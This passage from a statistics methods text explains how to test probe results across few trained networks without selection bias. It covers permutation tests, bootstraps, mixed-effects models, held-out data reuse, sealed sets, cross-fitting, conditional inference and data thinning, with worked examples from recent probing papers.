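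With five held-out networks per group, a one-sided t-test is significant at the 5% level only if the group means differ by at least 1.18 standard deviations of the individual networks' values. By a rough estimate from the AUC, the contrast-derived probes separated the architectures by 1.6 standard deviations. A test on a single split would detect a difference of that size about three times in four. The contrast-derived probes' advantage over the random-contrast probes is smaller, so it would be harder to detect.

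The result depends on which networks fall into which half, so the team has to choose the split before seeing results. Trying several splits and reporting the best would be another form of selection bias. Repeating the test with the halves swapped gives every network one score and lowers the threshold to about 0.78 standard deviations. But the two halves are then no longer strictly independent, because the team uses the networks in each half to choose the probes for the other.

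#### Permuting the labels over networks

A permutation test does not require normally distributed scores. The researchers keep the probes and scores fixed, shuffle the group labels of the held-out networks, and count how many groupings give a separation at least as large as the real one. The test assumes that if there were no real difference, swapping the labels would not change the distribution of scores. The smallest possible p-value is 0.004 with five held-out networks per group, which allow 252 groupings, but 0.17 with two per group, which allow only six.

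The researchers can also run a full permutation test, which shuffles the labels of all the networks and reruns the whole procedure for each shuffle. Unlike the label-permutation null, this test shuffles the held-out labels as well as the discovery labels. Every rerun has the same overlap between splits and the same images as the real analysis, so the comparison accounts for the dependence that each creates. The reruns must include any image filter that sets a minimum for each group, because such a filter uses the labels.

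With five networks per group, there are again 252 groupings, but swapping the names of the two groups doesn't change the result, so there are 126 distinct results and the smallest possible p-value is 0.008. For ten splits with two held-out networks per group, the test would take about ten million evaluations of warped images, which is about as many images as a network processes in 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10.

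The full test checks whether the two groups differ at all. This is not very informative for ResNets and transformers, which nobody expects to be identical. It would be more useful for PGD and TRADES, where the separation was 0.28 and a real difference is less certain. The test can't show that contrast-derived probes are better than random-contrast ones, because random-contrast probes also separate groups that really differ.

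#### Resampling networks and images together

None of these tests measures how much the result would change with new images. To include that uncertainty, researchers can use a two-way bootstrap. They randomly draw held-out networks from each group and images from the test set, allowing repeats in both. They then calculate the separation from the drawn networks' scores on the drawn images, repeat the draw and calculation several thousand times, and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

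Resampling only the images would seriously understate the uncertainty. In the earlier illustration, the networks contributed a variance of 0.10 to the separation, and 128 images in ten classes contributed about 0.008. Together they give a standard error of 0.33. The images alone would give 0.09, less than a third of that.

The bootstrap assumes that the sampled networks represent the whole population well, which a handful cannot do. On average, resampling five networks understates the variance by a fifth, and resampling two understates it by half. The two-way version also overstates the variance from errors specific to one network on one image, though these errors usually matter little.

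#### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates all the sources of variation at once. It describes each score as the sum of several parts:

score = group average + network effect + image effect + group-by-image effect + remaining noise

The network effect is how much one network's scores differ from its group's average. The group-by-image effect allows the difference between the groups to vary from image to image. If researchers leave out the group-by-image effect, the statistical model will treat a difference that depends on a few images as though it applied equally to all of them.

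This approach suits data with gaps well. In the probe experiment, the second image filter means that different networks are scored on different images. With a simple average, a network can then look robust only because its images were easy, but the model adjusts for how each image affects the scores. It assumes that the effects are roughly normal and add together, and it requires an estimate of how much networks vary, which is difficult with only a few of them.

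| Method | Main assumption | Covers new images? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank test over splits | Splits are independent | No |
| Corrected t-test over splits | The correlation between splits equals the share of networks held out | No |
| One score per network, one split | Networks are independent and their scores roughly normal | No |
| Permuting labels over networks | Labels are exchangeable if there is no difference | No |
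| Two-way bootstrap | The sampled networks and images represent their populations | Yes |
| Mixed-effects model | Effects are roughly normal and add together | Yes |

#### Choosing a test by the number of networks

With about five networks per group, researchers should use the full permutation test to test whether the groups differ. They have too few networks to test reliably whether one kind of probe is better than another, so they should publish each network's scores and describe that difference without a p-value.

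With about ten networks per group, researchers can fix one split in advance and compare the two kinds of probe using one value per held-out network. They should estimate the size of the effect separately, by averaging over many splits and their mirror images. The corrected t-test is a useful check because overlap between splits is unlikely to explain a result that passes it.

With 20 or more networks per group, a single split leaves at least ten in each group for the test. A two-way bootstrap or a mixed-effects model then becomes reasonable, and the conclusion can extend to new images as well as new networks.

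## Reusing held-out data, and alternatives when data is scarce

Held-out networks and test images give an unbiased result only until someone uses that result to make a choice. Suppose a team finds a weak separation, doubles the number of directions in the search, and measures the new probes on the same held-out networks. If it reports whichever probes did better, it has used the held-out networks to choose them. The mistake is easy to miss because the team derived both sets of probes from the discovery data alone.

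### Settings chosen on held-out results

A probe study requires choosing many settings. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani try four values of K (8, 16, 32 and 64), three numbers of probes per side (1, 2 and 4), and low, high or combined warp strength, which would make 36 combinations in a full grid. For the training methods, they also compare three layers and six pairs of groups. They do not say whether they chose their main setting before seeing any held-out results.

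With K = 32, the held-out separation was 1.16 with one probe per side, 1.10 with two and 1.08 with four. The headline result uses two probes per side, so the researchers did not pick the number that gave the largest separation. Picking it would have raised the reported figure by only 0.06.

The three results agree partly because they overlap. Each score is an average over the probes on each side, so the four-probe result includes the probes from the other two results. The averages imply that the second probe on each side separated the groups by about 1.04, and the third and fourth by about 1.06 on average, so the effect doesn't depend on one probe that did well by chance. But all three results come from the same 20 networks and 128 images, and if the difference happens to be larger in this sample than in general, all three are too high.

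The comparison also doesn't cover settings that the researchers didn't vary. They might have chosen the 72 starting warps, the image filter or the score formula after seeing earlier results, and every figure would then benefit from that choice. A team can also choose a setting for a reason other than a large separation, such as a wide lead over the control probes. To check for that, readers need the controls' results at every setting.

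If all 36 combinations were equally good, reporting the best one would add some bias, but less than choosing from 36 independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.9 between their errors and the standard error of 0.33 from the earlier illustration, the best result would be about 0.22 too high on average. That is much smaller than the 1.10 for the two architectures, but nearly as large as the 0.28 for PGD and TRADES.

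The choice of group pairs could matter more, since their separations ranged from −0.01 to 1.22. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani avoid bias from this choice by publishing all six pairs, including the one that hardly separated.

With repeated splits, it is easy to use every network for selection without noticing. Ten random splits hold out each network about five times, so the average over splits depends on all 20 networks. A team that chooses K by this average has no untouched network left for testing, even if it kept discovery and held-out networks apart within every split. It should choose K using only the discovery networks or set some networks aside before making any splits.

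### The best of many layers

Researchers who train activation probes face this problem in nearly every study, because they can train a probe on any layer and usually want to report the best one. Two papers from 2026 differ in how they choose the layer.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about a picture even when there is no picture. It trains activation probes to detect whether a model's answer to a question with a picture closely matches its answer without one. Some of these probes use attention heads, the parts of each layer that combine information from different places in the input. For these probes, the paper reports the best held-out test accuracy over all the heads and combined attention outputs at every layer, so the same test examples are used both to select the probe and to measure its accuracy.

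One of their data sets has only 33 examples. Testing on a fifth of them in each of three random splits gives about 21 test answers in total. The reported accuracy of 85.71% for a linear probe corresponds to 18 correct answers out of 21.

Suppose a model has 28 layers, each with 16 heads and one combined output, giving 476 places to train a probe. A probe guessing at random between two equally common classes would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of getting at least 18 of 21 right. But the best of 476 independent guessers would get at least 18 right about 30% of the time, and the best score would average 17.2, or 82%.

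The table repeats this calculation for the other data sets. It also gives the reported accuracy of linear probes for one model, Ovis2.5-2B, on attention outputs and on the residual stream, which is the running sum of the layers' outputs.

| Data set | Test answers for attention probes | Best of 476 guessing probes | Reported, attention | Reported, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 21 | 82% | 85.7% | 57.1% |
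| MMMU-Pro | 87 | 66% | 77.0% | 73.1% |
| VQA-RAD | 141 | 63% | 75.2% | 68.1% |
| All three | 243 | 60% | 74.1% | 71.4% |

The attention probes lead by 29 points on MedXpertQA, which has the fewest test answers, and by 3 to 7 points on the others, as one would expect if much of the largest lead were luck. Both kinds of probe do clearly better than the best guesser on the larger data sets, so they probably detect something real. But Ben-Levi and colleagues' summary of their results for this model cites an accuracy of up to 85% for linear probes on attention outputs, a figure that comes from the 21 MedXpertQA answers.

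This calculation is rough. Heads in the same model share information, so their probes are not independent. If the 476 probes were equivalent to 50 independent ones, the best one would average 74% on 21 answers by guessing. Guessing would score higher if one class were more common than the other. The calculation also assumes that the team averaged over the three splits before picking the best head. If the team instead picked the best head separately in each split, with seven answers each, guessing would score nearly 100%.

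Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Read-out*, keep the choice of layer separate from the test. They ask whether models that rate photographs contain more information about image quality than appears in their answers. Using 2,000 photographs with human ratings, they trained linear probes at every layer and chose the best by five-fold cross-validation on those photographs alone. On 2,015 test photographs, the chosen probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.92 with human ratings, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the models' own answers. With so many test photographs, choosing the layer on the test set would probably have inflated the probes' correlations only slightly, but choosing it separately avoids that bias.

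Before seeing any scores, Li and colleagues also decided what would count as a gap. The chosen probe had to beat the model's answer by at least 0.03, with a confidence interval above zero, on at least three of four test sets. Five of the six combinations of model and prompt met this criterion. The sixth fell short by 0.0002 on one test set, and they report it as a miss. A team that chose its threshold after seeing the scores could easily have picked one that all six passed.

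*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) measures the inflation in models trained on brain recordings by choosing the layer once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing by test score raised the result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it changed whether the chosen layer beat the output layer. The difference comes partly from the test score overrating the best layer and partly from the validation score sometimes leading to a worse choice.

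The inflation would have been smaller in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which tests 12 layers per model. It splits the data into three parts and chooses the layer for each part using the other two. Choosing the layer with the highest test score instead would have overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses cross-validation on its training data to choose among 32 layers.

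The choice of training epoch can matter more than the choice of layer. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on silhouettes, line drawings and pictures with misleading textures. One method scored 31.7% on line drawings when the researchers picked the epoch by test accuracy, but 19.0% when they picked it by validation accuracy on ordinary photographs. Across four methods and three test sets, the smallest such gap was 1.3 points. Test accuracy fluctuated a lot from epoch to epoch, and validation accuracy predicted it poorly.

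A selection rule can also change what a result measures. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measures how much accuracy medical probes lose when the text is not in textbook style. The average loss is 0.095 when researchers pick the best layer for each style, and 0.160 when they pick one layer using only textbook data. Someone who can't recognize the style of each text in advance should expect a loss closer to 0.160.

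### Reuse over a research program

A team may reuse its held-out data in its next study, and other teams may build on its published results. Machine learning researchers have reused popular test sets for years, with less damage than theory would allow. On newly collected test images, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% for ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, so the new images were probably just harder. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of machine learning competitions that also found little sign of substantial overfitting.

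Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of tuning on the test set. In each run they trained a model with 30 different settings, then picked one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. For eight CIFAR-10 architectures, the two methods tied in 48% of the runs, nearly always because they picked the same setting. The gain from using the test set averaged only about half the standard deviation between runs. The models' ranking also stayed nearly the same, provided the researchers tuned all of them on the test set.

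These results are less reassuring for probe studies. With thousands of test images, a setting is unlikely to score well by luck, and a bad learning rate hurts accuracy so much that the best setting is often obvious. A probe study may have only five held-out networks per group, so luck can affect its results more. Its main comparison can also become unfair if the team tunes K or the layer for the contrast-derived probes but not for the controls. Fregonara and colleagues likewise warn that a model tuned on the test set has an advantage over one tuned on validation data. A team that tunes one kind of probe should give the controls the same number of tuning attempts.

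Reusing a test set is riskier when each attempt returns detailed feedback. In theory, if each attempt returns only a few scores, the test set has to grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts to stay reliable. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the required size rises exponentially with the number of separate scores, until the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of attempts. Probe teams usually get detailed feedback, because they look at results for every class, layer and K.

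Reusing held-out data can also lead to bad individual decisions even when the final result is good. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies AI agents that repeatedly revise themselves and keep the revision that scores best on a benchmark. With 2,000 test items, nearly 20% of the accepted revisions brought no real improvement, although the agents improved a good deal overall. A probe team that adjusts one setting at a time could accept useless changes in the same way.

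#### The reusable holdout

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse held-out data many times in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Researchers can examine the training data freely but can query the held-out data only through a procedure called Thresholdout. For each query, it compares the results on the two data sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training result. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. After returning a fixed number of these noisy held-out results, it stops answering queries.

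For example, suppose the threshold is about 0.2. If one set of probes has a separation of 1.3 on the discovery data and 1.2 on the held-out data, the procedure returns 1.3, and the researchers learn only that the two results roughly agree. If another set has separations of 2.4 and 0.5, the procedure returns 0.5 plus a little noise, and the budget falls by one. The researchers learn that these probes failed, but the noise makes it hard to tune the next attempt to the quirks of the held-out data.

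Thresholdout is poorly suited to probe studies. A search picks the directions with the highest contrast on the discovery data, so results on the discovery and held-out data will usually differ, and nearly every question will use some of the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. That might be enough with thousands of images, but with five networks per group it would allow very few questions, and the added noise would hide most real differences.

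#### A sealed final set

A simpler protection is a sealed set of networks and images that nobody measures until every choice is final. The architecture comparison has plenty of images left for this, because the researchers considered only 256 of the 10,000 test images. For the networks, they could train five more seeds of each architecture. Before measuring the sealed set, they would write down the exact probes, the layer and warp strengths, the rule for keeping images, the controls and the statistical test.

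A sealed set also lets the team derive its final probes from all ten original networks per group. In the earlier example, where the best possible contrast is 2, probes from five discovery networks have a true contrast of 1.20, and using ten raises it to 1.60. The team can then test these probes on the sealed networks, since all the original networks were used to derive them.

In similar work on images, Li and colleagues consulted four test sets while developing a small edit that improves a model's quality ratings, and added two more only after finalizing the method. The improvement carried over to the new sets in six of eight combinations of model and data set. That is better evidence than further results on the first four sets would have been.

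A sealed set works only once. If the team changes its probes after a disappointing result, the sealed networks become discovery data, and the team needs new networks to test the next version.

### Cross-fitting with few networks

When there are too few networks to set some aside, cross-fitting lets each one be used for both discovery and testing, as long as no network is tested on probes it was used to choose. With two groups of five networks, a team can leave out one network from each group, derive probes from the other eight, and score the two it left out. After five rounds, each leaving out a different pair, the team has scored every network once.

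The table compares this with a single split for the same example, which has 32 directions, a best possible contrast of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 between seeds.

| Design | Discovery networks per group | True contrast of the probes | Networks tested per group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One split | 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Cross-fitting | 4 | 1.00 | 5 | At least 0.32 |

Cross-fitting gives better probes and a more precise test. The standard error would be 0.32 if the five rounds were independent, but any two rounds share three of their four discovery networks in each group, so the true standard error is probably higher. As with repeated splits, the average describes the procedure rather than one final set of probes.

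The team can use the same method to choose settings. Within each round, it tries every K and layer on three of the four discovery networks per group and checks them on the fourth. After rotating through all four, it picks the best setting, derives the probes again from all four networks, and uses them to score the networks left out of that round. This takes more computing but no extra networks. It works only if the team repeats every choice within each round.

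### Conditional inference

Statisticians can also select and test on all the data, then correct the test for the selection. The corrected test measures how unusual the result is among repetitions of the experiment in which the search would have made the same choice.

For example, suppose the best of 32 independent directions measures 3.0 standard deviations above zero and the runner-up measures 2.8. For a direction fixed in advance, 3.0 would have a one-sided p-value of 0.0013. But this direction was selected because it beat the runner-up, so its result should be compared only with results above 2.8. With no real effect, 53% of those would be 3.0 or higher, so the conditional p-value is 0.53. If the runner-up had measured 1.5, the conditional p-value would be 0.02.

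Neufeld and colleagues explain why conditional intervals can be better than widening every confidence interval to allow for the number of candidates. They simulated one candidate with a real effect and several without, and used widened 90% intervals. The interval for the winner contained its true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a candidate with no effect won. Conditional intervals are meant to be reliable whichever candidate wins.

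But when the choice was close, conditional intervals can be extremely wide, and in some standard problems their average width is infinite. They also require an exact mathematical description of the selection rule, which is impossible to write for an informal look through plots. The usual formulas assume normally distributed errors with a known variance. A contrast with 32 directions has 528 distinct entries, so fully describing how its errors vary together takes 139,656 numbers, which can't be estimated reliably from ten or twenty networks.

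Data carving is a compromise in which researchers choose the probes with part of the data, as in an ordinary split, but test them with all of it and correct for the choice. It has more statistical power than splitting, but it is harder to calculate, and general software is not readily available.

### Data thinning

Data thinning splits the noise in each measurement instead of dividing the measurements into two sets. Suppose a measurement Y has normally distributed noise with a known variance σ². A researcher draws a random number Z from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance, and calculates

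Y₁ = Y + Z and Y₂ = Y − Z

If Y is 10 and Z is 1.4, the two versions are 11.4 and 8.6. Both have the same mean as Y and twice its variance. Their covariance is Var(Y) − Var(Z), which is zero, so they are independent because they are normal. The researcher can choose probes with Y₁ and test them with Y₂ using ordinary methods. If the assumed variance is too small, the covariance stays positive and some double dipping remains.

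A version of thinning for counts solves a problem that ordinary splitting can't. In *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) examine the practice of grouping cells by gene activity and then testing which genes differ between the groups. They simulated 500 identical cells, divided them into two clusters, and got small p-values for all five genes. Holding out some cells for the test does not help, because the researcher has to use the held-out cells' gene activity to assign them to clusters. They instead divide each count at random, so 12 readings of a gene in one cell might become 7 and 5. The two parts are independent if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events.

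#### Thinning does not create new networks

In a probe study, if Z matches only the error from images, thinning leaves the error from networks in place, and both versions still contain the same chance effects of the seeds.

In the earlier example with 200 images, the model part of the variance was 0.10 and the image part 0.005. If Z has a variance of 0.005, each version has a variance of 0.11, and their covariance is 0.10. The direction that scores best of 32 on the first version has an average apparent effect of 0.69 on that version and 0.62 on the second, although the true effect is zero. Using new photographs gave a similar average of 0.64. Adding noise to activations has the same weakness, because both noisy copies come from the same network.

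A larger Z could also cancel the variation between seeds if the team knew the variance. But with five networks per group, an estimate of that variance has a standard error of about 50%. If the team used half the true variance, half of the covariance would remain. Even perfect thinning would only split the measured contrasts. The team still has to run a network on a warped picture to get the probe score, and thinning can't supply an extra network.

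Training more seeds removes the problem for a fixed recipe, and for small image networks this is often easier than an elaborate correction. Fregonara and colleagues trained their 36,000 models in about 8,000 GPU hours, an average of 13 minutes per model, although many of those models were much smaller than a ResNet-18.
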